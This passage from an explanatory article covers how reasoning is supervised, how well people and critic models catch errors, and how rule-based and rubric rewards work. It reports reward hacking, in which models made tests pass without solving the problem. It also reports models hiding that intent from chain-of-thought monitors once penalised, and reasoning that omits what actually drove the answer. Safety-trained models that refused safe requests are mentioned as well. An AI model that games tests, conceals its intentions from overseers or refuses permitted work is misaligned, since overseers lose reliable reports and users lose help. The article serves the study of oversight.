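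The coverage condition is hard to meet for language models. A model's situation is all the text so far, so two solutions share a situation only if their text is identical up to that point. Jia and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion of DPO that coverage of single tokens then amounts to coverage of whole solutions. If training makes each of 50 good steps 1.2 times as likely, the complete solution becomes about 9,100 times as likely. C then grows exponentially with length, so the slower growth of H^(3/2) helps little.

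Emadi starts from that difficulty. He groups texts by meaning, so that "therefore x = 5" counts the same as "thus we conclude x equals 5", and asks how much a final result can reveal about one early step. His main assumption is that every later step blurs the difference between a good and a bad start, leaving at most a share η of it, with η below 1. If k steps lie between the early step and the result, telling good from bad takes at least this many outcomes:

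n ≥ (1 − ε)² / (η^k · Δ²)

Δ² measures how different the two situations were to begin with, and ε is the acceptable error. With Δ² = 0.1, a million outcomes can tell the two situations apart from about 110 steps back if η = 0.9, but only 32 if η = 0.7. Doubling the data at η = 0.9 adds fewer than seven steps. Sampling many continuations from the same point does not help much, because their results are correlated. If the correlation is 0.2, any number of continuations gives at most as much information as five independent ones.

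To see why the signal fades, suppose each remaining step goes wrong 10% of the time and the model never repairs a mistake. With 50 steps to go, a solution that is right so far ends correctly 0.5% of the time, and one that is already wrong never does. Nearly all solutions of both kinds fail, so their outcomes barely distinguish them. If each step goes wrong only 1% of the time, a solution that is right so far ends correctly 61% of the time, and a handful of outcomes is enough to tell the two kinds apart. By this arithmetic, outcome supervision should detect mistakes further from the end as models become more reliable.

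Emadi notes that his setting lies outside the one Jia and colleagues studied, because coverage in it worsens exponentially with length, so the two results do not contradict each other. Emadi also asks a different question, whether the data can identify one faulty step, while Jia and colleagues bound the error in overall performance. A step that hardly changes the current model's chance of success may be impossible to judge from outcomes, but an error in it may also do little harm to that model's performance. The error matters more if people want to rely on the reasoning itself.

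### Step labels without people

Outcomes can also serve as a source of step labels, if developers are willing to pay for computation. They cut a solution off after a step, let a model finish it several times, and count how many of the endings are right. For the savings answer, eight tries from each point might give:

| Starting point | Share of endings that are right | Change |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 0.50 | |
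| After step 1 (1.1025) | 0.75 | +0.25 |
| After step 2 (1.1525) | 0.125 | −0.625 |
| After step 3 (305) | 0 | −0.125 |

*Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), on writing tests that reveal faults in programs, then labels each step by comparing its share with the previous step's. The first step, or any step that follows a share of zero, is labelled good if its own share is at least 0.5.

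These shares estimate the chance of reaching the correct answer after a step, not whether the step itself is correct. The mistaken step "add 0.05" can get a high share and be labelled good if the model often corrects it later. A sound step can get a low share because the rest of the solution is too hard for the model finishing it, and a stronger model would give the same step a different label. An irrelevant remark, such as the one about tax, doesn't change the share, so this method cannot detect it.

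The way developers turn the shares into rewards also matters. The changes in the last column add up to −0.5, which is the final result (0) minus the starting share (0.5). Rewarding the changes is therefore equivalent to rewarding the result, but spreads the reward over the steps. Rewarding the shares themselves can favour repetition. A solution that restated 1.1025 ten times would receive 0.75 each time, a total of 7.5, while a correct three-step solution could receive at most 3. Jia and colleagues prove that rewarding the exact changes does not alter which behaviour is best. They also construct a case in which training on the shares loses at least a third of the achievable score.

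Other methods label steps without sampling. *PRO-Step* (2026) uses a second language model to label the steps of models that search for documents before they answer. Developers can also guarantee correct labels by building solutions with known mistakes, as in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*.

*LeanPRM* (2026) translates each step of a proof into Lean, a language whose proof checker accepts or rejects it. The checker's verdict can still differ from a human judgement. In one example it rejected a sound step, that x − y divides xᵐ − yᵐ, because the translation had named a theorem in a form that Lean did not recognise. The reward model also tended to flag errors earlier than the reference labels in ProcessBench, a test of finding the first mistake. The team suspects this is because their labels mark any unjustified step, while ProcessBench marks one only if the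 gap affects whether the solution is valid. They have not tested this explanation.

### What is left for people to label

In research from 2026, people mostly check the automatic labels. For the work on program tests, they checked 450 step labels and corrected 46, or about 10%. They started from the existing labels, which may have made them more likely to agree. The *PRO-Step* team labelled 50 traces themselves and agreed with their labelling model on 84% of steps. Both samples are far smaller than the 2023 set of 800,000 labels.

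An overall agreement rate can hide low agreement on one kind of step. The *PRO-Step* team also compared their labels with those of a leading commercial-grade model, using a scale on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer, 0.52 for searches and only 0.12 for steps of pure reasoning. The team attributes the low reasoning score to a vague question, which asked whether a thought added "new useful information". Step labels were meant to judge reasoning, but it made up just 10% of the steps checked, so its low score barely affected the overall rate.

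Much of the training that might have used human step labels now relies on checked answers instead. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, learned its reasoning largely from rewards for correct results. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that a model can game learned step scorers, and proposes fixed programs that check each step. Neither approach helps when no program can tell good work from bad. Uesato and colleagues would use outcomes where a reliable and complete measure exists and judge the process elsewhere, which still seems sensible here. An expert can question the steps of a legal argument or a patient's treatment plan long before anyone knows the result.

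The large AI companies have not disclosed how much they still pay for human step labels. Josh Dzieza reported that contractors were still writing out step-by-step reasoning for them in 2026, but these written traces are demonstrations rather than step labels, and the model may learn from them by imitation alone.

### When the reward reaches the reasoning

Both early teams expected process supervision to be safer as well as more precise. Lightman and colleagues argued that it rewards a model directly for reasoning that people endorse, rather than for results it might reach in some other way. Uesato and colleagues gave the example of an assistant trained to maximise users' satisfaction, which could learn to steer them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people judge each action separately, later changes in what they want do not add to the assistant's reward.

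The problem is that the reward goes to the text of the reasoning. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI studied models that cheat on programming tasks, for example by making the tests pass without solving the problem. A second model that read their reasoning could catch far more cheating than a monitor that saw only actions and outputs, even when the second model was weaker than the one it monitored.

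The team then made the monitor's verdict part of the reward, so that training penalised a model for reasoning about cheating. This helped when training was light. With heavier training, the model kept cheating but its reasoning no longer revealed the intention, so the monitor could not detect it.

Something similar happened by accident at Google when a penalty for taking shortcuts reached a model's written reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use the case to explain why the company does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives figures from one small training run that was not part of any production model. Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that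 suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% is a fair measure of the increase in shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number missing from the model's reasoning rose from about 11 to 46, while the number that appeared in it fell only from 89 to 80. Someone reading the reasoning would still have found most of the shortcuts, but would have missed about four times as many as before.

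The penalty is probably why the model stopped mentioning its shortcuts, because in a comparable run where the reward could not depend on the reasoning, such mentions stayed roughly constant. It is less clear that the penalty caused the additional shortcuts, since ordinary reinforcement learning can produce those by itself.

How dangerous this is depends on what developers do with the reasoning. If they only read it, or label it to train a separate reward model that chooses among finished solutions, as Lightman and colleagues did, nothing trains the model to change how it writes its reasoning. Once the score becomes a reward, the model learns to write reasoning that scores well. Developers can use a step scorer built for selection to provide that reward without collecting new labels.

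Even then, the result depends on what is being rewarded. A model that loses reward for writing "add 0.05" when it should multiply can learn to multiply, which leads to a better answer. After training on the process reward in Uesato and colleagues' experiment, the rate of faulty working was 3.8%, as judged by people rather than by the reward model. But penalising an admission such as "I'll just make the tests pass" mostly teaches the model to leave it out, because the model can do that and still take the shortcut. Even reasoning that was never rewarded or penalised is useful to an overseer only if it reflects how the model reached its answer and the overseer can spot what is wrong with it.

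## Can people tell when a model's reasoning is wrong?

An overseer has to notice a bad step before they can mark it, edit it or comment on it. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how often ordinary readers notice errors by planting some in a model's reasoning and asking 800 people whether they saw any.

### Omissions, contradictions and inventions

The reasoning concerned 400 moral situations, each presented as a picture with a short text. GPT-4V reasoned step by step to a verdict of acceptable or unacceptable. A newer model and two people checked that the reasoning was sound. The team then left some of it alone and edited the rest to contain one type of error. In the savings answer, the errors might look like this:

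| Error | What the team did | Savings example |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Removed a step or premise that the conclusion needs | "After two years the factor is 1.1025. The interest is 315.25." |
| Contradiction | Made one step conflict with another | "The interest compounds, so every year earns the same 100." |
| Invention | Added a detail that the picture and text do not support | "The interest is tax-free." |

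Each participant saw one situation with one piece of reasoning. They first said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. Then they rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements:

| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
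| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invention | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

About one in six participants reported an error in sound reasoning. Participants did not have to say where the error was, so some who reported one in flawed reasoning had presumably not found the planted error. If 15.5% would have reported an error regardless, only 28% of the others noticed an omission, and just over 60% noticed a contradiction or an invention. False alarms make up a larger share of reports when most reasoning is sound. If one reasoning trace in ten had an omission and the rest were sound, only 22% of reports would be correct at these rates.

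Omissions are harder to notice than contradictions or inventions because the reader has to know what should have been there. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some readers may also have thought the missing step too obvious to state. Six models given the same task caught 30 to 68% of omissions, compared with 70 to 94% of contradictions. Omissions were also the most common error in those models' own reasoning, so readers are likely to encounter the type of error they miss most.

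People who missed an error trusted the system almost as much as people who had read sound reasoning (trust ratings of 3.12 and 3.23). People who reported an error rated their trust at 1.99. The study cannot show whether people trusted the system because they missed the error or missed the error because they already agreed with the verdict.

The team also varied the tone. With neutral wording, 47.0% of participants reported an error. With confident wording such as "definitely" or "without doubt", 40.5% did, although participants' agreement and trust hardly changed. Both figures appear to include responses to sound reasoning, because the reporting rate for the three types of error averages about 58%. Confident wording may therefore have made people less willing to report an error, whether or not there was one, without making them worse at telling good reasoning from bad.

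### From casual readers to trained overseers

Park and colleagues say they measured the casual scrutiny people give to text they might otherwise skim, not how well people do in a thorough review. Each participant judged one item, without practice or feedback. Moral verdicts are also hard to check because readers can't redo a sum or look up the right answer.

The people who labelled steps for OpenAI's 2023 mathematics dataset had passed a test and knew the correct final answer, so we can't assume they missed 60% of omissions.

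Even so, training may not remove the problem with omissions, because an overseer who marks a solution step by step has no place to mark a missing step. Surface features can also sway people evaluating answers deliberately. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators relied heavily on an answer's length, formality and number of citations.

Clearer instructions might help people find errors, but Park and colleagues tested them only on a model. When they asked it a general question about errors, it caught 31% of omissions. When they described the types of error to look for, it caught 79%. The false alarm rate was 20% in both cases. With a prompt aimed only at omissions, the model caught 90%, but the false alarm rate rose to 50%.

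### Predicting the answer from the reasoning

Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, tested more knowledgeable readers on a different task. Seven computer science graduate students who work with language models read harmful requests, such as how to smuggle drugs, and the reasoning a model wrote before answering. They had to predict whether the answer would be safe (a refusal, for example) or unsafe. One group could first study 100 examples with the outcomes marked. Both groups then judged 60 new cases:

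| Group | Accuracy | F1 score | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| With examples | 76% | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| Without examples | 78% | 0.57 | 0.50 |

The F1 score combines the share of "safe" predictions that were right with the share of safe answers that the readers identified. A perfect score is 1. Agreement runs from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect).

Someone who always guessed "unsafe" could have come close to an accuracy of 76 or 78%, because up to three quarters of the answers in data of this kind were unsafe. The examples did not help, although seven people are too few to show that the examples did harm. In interviews, readers said they had relied on cues such as the length of the reasoning or the word "illegal", which did not predict the answer. One spent over an hour on the examples without finding a consistent strategy. Another thought it would take at least 12 hours to study them fully.

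The readers may not have been at fault, because GPT-4.1 also did poorly when given the same text. Chan and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on the model's activations, the numbers a network computes as it writes. On one of the full test sets, the classifier had an F1 score of 0.69, compared with 0.52 for a small version of GPT-4.1 that was given the reasoning. The activations therefore contained some information about the coming answer that was missing from the text, or at least hard to find there. In one case, the model wrote that the request was illegal and that it should not respond, but then gave the harmful instructions.

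The study used only harmful requests, and it tested open models whose further training on mathematics and science had weakened their refusals. Other models' reasoning may be a better guide to their answers.

### Finding the error in a hundred steps

Reasoning traces are often long, which makes them harder to check. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, asked nine experienced users to find the errors in a sample trace and explain them. The users took different approaches. One first asked whether the model's plan was reasonable, another checked the key assumptions and results, and a third looked for mistakes where the model repeated itself.

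They had similar complaints, though. Three said the trace was too long or lacked a summary. Four could not connect premises to conclusions, which is difficult when a model goes back and revises earlier steps. Some checked claims against their own knowledge or the web, and one wanted a tool that would review each step.

The team built such a tool, ReasonDiag. It splits a trace into sentences and identifies the earlier sentences each one depends on. It checks factual claims against web sources and translates logical steps into formulas that a program can test. A diagram then lets the user follow an error from its source to the final answer. One user traced a wrong answer about a baseball player's 1977 season back to a figure that was first given as uncertain in the trace. Later steps repeated it as fact, with no new evidence.

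Sixteen people tried a tool called ReasonDiag and gave it an average rating of 6.25 out of 7 for helping them locate errors. The study does not establish that they diagnosed errors better with it, because there was no comparison group reading plain text and the ratings don't measure how many errors people found.

The team tested the automatic checks separately on 13 traces with 1,171 checkable sentences. On average, the tool flagged 80% of the sentences with errors, but only 31% of the sentences it flagged contained errors. GPT-5 with a simple prompt flagged 66% of the sentences with errors, and 43% of its flags were correct. The team preferred to catch more errors even if that meant more false alarms, reasoning that a user can dismiss a false alarm more easily than search a long trace for a missed error. This works only if users keep checking the flags after finding that most are wrong.

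### Right answers from wrong working

A patient expert who reads every line can still be misled, because reasoning can be valid without being faithful. Reasoning is valid if its steps lead to the answer, and faithful if it reflects how the model reached that answer. The hurried edit of the savings answer had invalid reasoning but a correct result. If a model remembered 315.25 and then wrote out the correct multiplication, its reasoning would be valid but unfaithful.

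Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, studied validity with computer-generated school mathematics problems. For each problem, a program knows which quantities every step should use, so it can check the working without human judgement. The team trained small models, about the size of GPT-2, only on valid working for problems with up to 15 operations. They then tested the models on longer problems:

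| Operations in the problem | Correct answers | Correct answers with invalid working |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% |

On the longest problems, nearly a third of the correct answers came with invalid reasoning. In about half of those cases, the reasoning was garbled or included quantities that weren't properly defined, which a careful reader might notice. In the other half, the reasoning looked fine on its own, and the error appeared only when the program compared the reasoning with the problem.

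In the team's example, a salt marsh has 21 manatees, each with 21 salivary glands. To count the organs in one manatee, the model should add the salivary glands to the other organs. If it adds the number of manatees instead, the method makes no sense but the total is still right, so a reader who only checks the arithmetic will accept it.

Reasoning can help a model even when it is unreadable. In another experiment, the team scrambled the words in the opening of each training trace. The models learned to write scrambled openings too, so none of their traces were valid. With the lightest scrambling, they still solved 60.1% of the longest problems, slightly more than the model trained on unscrambled traces. With somewhat heavier scrambling, they solved 75% of the problems with 15 operations, while a model trained to give only the answer solved 25%.

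Puduppully and colleagues say their figures should not be applied directly to leading models, because their own models were tiny and their problems artificial. They also did not measure faithfulness, and an invalid trace does not prove that the model did no useful reasoning internally. Still, the working became less reliable as the problems became harder than those in training, even though the training data was clean and the models had no incentive to hide anything. An overseer is most likely to need the working on hard problems, because their answers are difficult to check directly.

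Faithfulness is harder to test because nobody can directly observe how a model reached its answer. Puduppully and colleagues cite *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) as evidence that reasoning can leave out important influences on the answer. For example, a user might write "I think it's 305" and the model might answer 305 because of that, but mention only interest rates in its reasoning. An overseer could still find the bad arithmetic but would not learn that the model had deferred to the user. The study by Chan and colleagues also suggests that reasoning can be incomplete, since the activations predicted the answer better than the text did. Penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning can make such gaps worse, as Google's accidental training run showed.

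### When another model points out the mistakes

A second model's critique of an answer could help people find errors they miss. In an early test of this idea in 2022, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI showed people a model's critiques of summaries, which helped them find flaws they would otherwise have missed.

In 2024 the company introduced CriticGPT, a model trained to find mistakes in other models' answers. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) summarises the result as mixed. CriticGPT did better than individual people, but people working with it did not do better than CriticGPT alone. A critic that reports more real flaws also tends to invent more. For example, if the critic wrongly objects to 1.1025 × 1.05 and the overseer believes it, a correct answer becomes a bad one in the training data.

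Jain and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, then ran their own fact-checking experiments, in which people judged whether single sentences from answers by Google's Gemini were accurate. An AI checker that could search the web was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% for an individual person. But the checker was right on only about 60% of the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, and people did better on those. Using the majority human verdict for these 280 sentences and the checker's verdict for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

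The team then showed different groups different parts of the checker's output for the uncertain sentences. People with no help were right 69.3% of the time, while those who saw search results and quotations from sources, without the checker's conclusions, were right 73.3% of the time. Most other forms of help made no clear difference to overall accuracy. People who saw the checker's reasoning and verdict as well as the evidence did much better if the verdict was right, reaching 86%, but significantly worse than unassisted people if it was wrong. Quotations alone helped when the checker was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong.

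The team repeated the study with the same pool of people, who had become better at the task. Their unassisted accuracy on the full set had risen to 82.7%. The quotations no longer helped, and showing the checker's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate overall.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, looked at a wider range of tasks, including spotting deception and judging whether an AI agent's plan is safe. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people and used the most common answer from three people on each question. Some people saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet, an Anthropic model, with a short reason for each. Others worked through a question that Gemini had divided into parts, with most of the parts already filled in:

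| Help | Overall accuracy | Accuracy where the model was wrong | Accuracy where the model was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible answers from Sonnet | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% | Up 7.3 points |
| Parts filled in by Gemini | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% | Up 11.5 points |

Overall accuracy barely changed with Sonnet's help because gains on some questions nearly offset losses on others. Sonnet alone was wrong on about 35% of the questions. People's accuracy fell by 16.1 points on these, which lowered the total by 5.6 points. It rose by 7.3 points on the other 65%, which raised the total by 4.8. People caught far fewer of the model's mistakes, and catching mistakes is the main reason to have a person check a model. On detailed plans that were unsafe, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with Sonnet's help and to 84.9% with Gemini's.

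Giving people several answers to choose from did not prevent this. In a set of questions about deception by models, Sonnet sometimes ranked a wrong answer first but also listed the right one. In those cases, people who chose from the list picked the right answer only 11% of the time, even though the list was in random order and they could not see Sonnet's ranking.

Shi and colleagues warn that they compared groups and did not establish that the help caused the difference. But the pattern matches what Jain and colleagues found when they showed people a verdict with reasons.

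Professional training does not fully protect people from a model's mistakes. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions with and without a language model. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the model. But when a physician had been right alone and the model was wrong, they kept the right answer only 64.6% of the time (margin of error 51% to 78%). A hospital might accept these errors in return for higher overall accuracy, but they are worse for someone collecting training data, because the physician's wrong answer enters the data as an expert's confirmation of the model's mistake.

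Explanations can also help people catch errors. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested several kinds of support on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. People who read the model's explanations accepted 89.2% of its correct answers but corrected only 47.5% of its wrong ones, though this was the best result on both counts.

The results may differ from those of the fact-checking study because some explanations are easier to check than others. An LSAT question contains everything needed to test the argument, so readers can sometimes spot a bad explanation from the text alone. An explanation of why a historical claim is true relies on other claims about the world, which readers have to take on trust. If this is right, a critique of the savings answer should help more when it points to "add 0.05", which the overseer can check in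 seconds, than when it points to an error in the tax remark under some country's law. This is a guess based on two quite different studies, and a direct test would need to vary how easily people can check the critique.

### Judging first and seeing the analysis second

Overseers can also make up their own minds before they see a model's output. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which asking people for an initial decision made them less likely to rely too heavily on AI advice. Shi and colleagues suggest the same approach for overseers but did not test it.

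In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) collected data to train AI agents not to reveal private information in the emails and messages they write. Their 599 annotators read a situation and two possible messages. They marked whether each message leaked something sensitive or left out something the task needed, then chose the better message and explained why.

After an annotator had submitted all this, the website showed a model's analysis, which listed the pieces of information in each message and marked those that appeared in only one message. It did not include any judgement about whether a piece of information was private or relevant. The annotator could then revise the labels, the choice and the explanation, for example after overlooking a bank balance in a long email. The analysis could not influence the annotator's first judgement because it appeared only after that judgement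 was submitted.

This design has two safeguards. The annotator commits to a judgement before seeing the model's analysis, and the model supplies observations without a verdict, much as the quotations did in the fact-checking study. Tamber and colleagues were building a dataset rather than testing the procedure, so it remains uncertain how much either safeguard helps. The design also takes more time, since people may have to consider the same messages twice. But if developers store both judgements, they can see how often the analysis changed someone's mind and check a sample of those changes to see whether they were improvements.

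Annotators agreed fairly well on which message was better (78.1% of the time) and on whether a message leaked something (78.4%). Their agreement on omissions (75.8%) was only slightly above chance. They marked omissions in only 16.5% of messages, so two people marking messages at random at that rate would agree about 72% of the time.

Omissions were hard to judge partly because annotators did not see the emails, files and notes that the agent had used. They mostly noticed that one message lacked something because the other included it. The side-by-side comparison used for preference labels therefore has an advantage over reading one answer alone. But when both messages leave something out, annotators need another way to know what a good message should contain.

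## What changes when overseers work from written rules?

With a written rule, an overseer knows what to look for even if neither answer contains it. The overseer also checks whether an answer breaks a specific rule, instead of choosing the better of two answers as in preference labelling.

Suppose rule 7 is that any claim about tax must name the country it holds for. Here is the verdict on four versions of the savings answer:

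| Answer | Rule 7 |
|---|---|
| The interest is 305, and it is tax-free. | Broken |
| The interest is 315.25, and it is tax-free. | Broken |
| The interest is 315.25. | Kept |
| The interest is 305, and in France it is tax-free. | Kept |

A preference label for the second answer over the first would reward its tax remark along with its sum, but the rule check marks the remark as a fault in both. Overseers can conveniently apply the check without knowing tax law, but this is also why the last answer passes with a wrong sum and an unchecked claim. Developers know what each verdict is about, even though it is as brief as a preference label.

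### Paying people to provoke violations

DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022) describes Sparrow, an early chatbot trained this way. Its rules included not making threats, not insulting anyone and not pretending to be a person. The team drew them up from existing research on harmful language and from talks with experts.

Study participants picked the best of several answers, which gave ordinary preference labels. In a separate task, they chatted with Sparrow and tried to trick it into breaking a rule, since polite conversation would have produced few threats or other violations to learn from. The team used these conversations to train a rule model that detects when an answer breaks a rule. This model and a separate preference reward model both supplied rewards in reinforcement learning.

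After training, Sparrow broke its rules in 8% of participants' attempts to trick it, compared with about a quarter of attempts for the original model. Sparrow was also trained on preference labels, so the improvement can't be attributed to the rules alone.

### Models take over the checking

Three months later, Anthropic handed most of this work to a model. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, wrote 16 principles about avoiding harm and used no human labels for harm at all. Their training had two stages:

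1. The model answers a request designed to draw out something harmful. It then criticises its own answer in the light of a principle drawn at random, and rewrites it. After four rounds of this, the developers fine-tune a model on the revisions.
2. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each request, and another model picks the one that better fits a randomly drawn principle. The team collected 182,831 of these choices and mixed them with 135,296 human preference labels for helpfulness. A reward model trained on the mixture then guided reinforcement learning.

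The first stage resembles learning from human critiques, except that a model writes the critiques. The second stage again produces preference labels, but a model chooses the preferred answer using a written principle. People wrote the principles and a few worked examples, and they still judged helpfulness.

Crowdworkers found the model trained with written rules less harmful than one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The comparison was somewhat unfair, though. The people who had labelled harm earlier were told only to choose the less harmful answer, so they often rewarded a flat "I can't answer that". The crowdworkers who tested the finished models were also told to prefer answers that explained the objection. As Bai and colleagues acknowledge, the older model was therefore marked down for the kind of refusal its training had rewarded. Adding the later instruction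 to the original ones might have closed part of the gap.

Written rules are quick to change. With too much training, the model became preachy and told people "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in reply to hostile questions. The team rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, and the answers seemed to improve. With human labels, the team would have had to collect new ones to make the same change.

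### One verdict per rule

A principle such as "choose the less harmful answer" still leaves the model to decide what counts as harmful. An OpenAI team wanted tighter control. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, broke their policy into yes-or-no statements, for example that an answer contains a short apology or that it criticises the user. A grader model estimates the probability that each statement is true, and the reward is:

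total reward = reward model's score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Most of the φ terms are these probabilities, and each w is a weight. To set the weights, the team had a model write answers whose correct ranking was known in advance, such as a good refusal, a judgemental refusal and a harmful answer. It then adjusted the weights so that, as far as possible, every better answer scored at least 1 point higher than every worse one.

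Suppose an ordinary reward model gives 2.0 to a savings answer that calls the interest tax-free and 1.5 to one that leaves tax out. The grader estimates the probability that each answer breaks rule 7 as 0.9 for the first and 0.05 for the second. Multiplying these probabilities by a weight of −2 and adding them to the scores gives totals of 0.2 and 1.4, so the better answer now leads by 1.2.

For comparison, the team trained another model on human safety data. The annotators had worked with similar instructions for months. They rated four answers to each request from 1 to 7, and the team turned the ratings into comparisons for a reward model. Both models therefore started from written rules, but only the first kept a separate verdict on each one. Researchers then judged the answers without knowing which model had written them:

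| Safety training | Free of disallowed content | Safe requests not refused | Combined score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human ratings | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

Training on human ratings produced the safest model, but it refused about one safe request in seven. The model trained with rule-based rewards was slightly less safe but avoided most of those refusals. Its lead over the model with no safety training was only 1.3 points in this comparison, close to the margin of error. The benefit was much clearer on a public set of 790 unsafe requests, where an automatic check found no disallowed content in 69% of answers with no safety training, 96% with rule-based rewards and 99.8% with human ratings.

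In a first attempt, the model trained on human data refused every safe request in the test because the annotators had seen too few bad refusals of safe requests to rank low, and the team had to repair the data. A reward model can learn a rule from comparisons only if they include answers that break it, whereas a grader can be given the rule directly.

Mu and colleagues also encountered a real version of rule 7. In one experiment, some annotators favoured answers to people in distress that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not help someone in another country.

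People still wrote the policy and the statements. The researchers also labelled 518 answers by hand to tune the grader's instructions, while Sparrow had needed more than 14,000 annotated conversations. But the method depends heavily on a capable grader. The largest grader matched the researchers' labels 93.6% of the time, while the next largest matched them only 74.8% of the time.

### From a checklist to a document the model knows

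Unlike the previous two methods, deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced at the end of 2024, trains the model to reason about the rules itself. Given a request and the relevant policy, which people have written, a model reasons about how the policy applies and then answers. Developers then train on the reasoning and the answer without the policy in the prompt, so the model has to learn to recall it. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) uses a variant in which a stronger model writes the examples and a weaker one learns from them. An overseer who reads such reasoning can see which rule the model cited, although that rule did not necessarily decide the answer.

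The rules have grown into long public documents. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by their source, so a developer's instruction normally overrides a user's. Anthropic's constitution sets out how its Claude models should act and why. People at both companies write and revise these documents, and models can use them to write training examples or grade answers.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) studied how far training on such a text carries over to situations it doesn't mention, using older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour to about zero in one test of fictional dilemmas. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well also helped. Training on cases that resembled the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

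That is encouraging, but Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, is more cautious. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both accounts can be true, since some material can generalize well even if most does not. A developer who had taught a model rule 7 would still need to test whether it also names the country when it talks about tenancy law.

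### Rubrics and their arithmetic

General rules suit faults that can turn up in any answer. Overseers can also write a rubric for judging answers to one particular question. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), for example, has 5,000 health conversations and grading criteria written by 262 physicians. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, depending on how much the physician thinks it matters. A grader model checks which criteria an answer meets, and the score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible.

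A rubric for the savings question might award 5 points for the figure 315.25, 3 for multiplying by 1.05 in each of the three years, and 2 for using no more than 40 words. Breaking rule 7 costs 4 points. The highest possible total is 10:

| Answer | Points | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Adds 0.05 in the third year, gives 305, "tax-free" | 2 − 4 | −0.2 |
| The same, with only the figure corrected to 315.25 | 5 + 2 − 4 | 0.3 |
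| Right method and figure, "tax-free" | 5 + 3 + 2 − 4 | 0.6 |
| The figure 315.25 and nothing else | 5 + 2 | 0.7 |
| Right method and figure, no tax remark | 5 + 3 + 2 | 1.0 |

Reinforcement learning can use these scores directly as rewards. Unlike a preference label, the score penalizes the hurried correction in the second row for both its method and its tax remark. But the third and fourth rows show that whoever chose the weights decided, perhaps without noticing, that a stray tax remark is worse than showing no working.

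Writing good criteria takes skill. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) recommend splitting criteria as finely as is practical, tying them to what the user wanted, and calibrating the model that grades answers against them. They work for the data supplier Surge AI, so they have a commercial interest in the method.

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used rubrics to train models for medicine and science. The study, done at Scale AI, reports a score of 0.319 on part of HealthBench, compared with 0.249 for a model trained on a model judge's ratings of each answer. The best version used one overall score from a judge that saw all the criteria, instead of adding up points. HealthBench also grades with rubrics, which presumably favours a model trained on them, and the baseline used ratings rather than preference labels. The safety experiment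 by Mu and colleagues is closer to a direct comparison with human preferences, but it covers only when and how a model should refuse.

### When the grader has bad taste

Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* lists several biases in model graders, including a tendency to score long answers and the grader's own writing higher. Researchers at Meta found in September 2026 that a rubric does not necessarily remove these biases.

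Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) cut a section, such as the introduction or conclusion, out of published computer science papers and had a model write a replacement of about the same length. Two model judges, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, preferred the replacement to the expert's original in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged. When GPT-5.6 wrote a rubric for each task, the model's section scored higher than the expert's every time. The rubrics rewarded breadth and fluency, and penalised experts for things they had left out on purpose.

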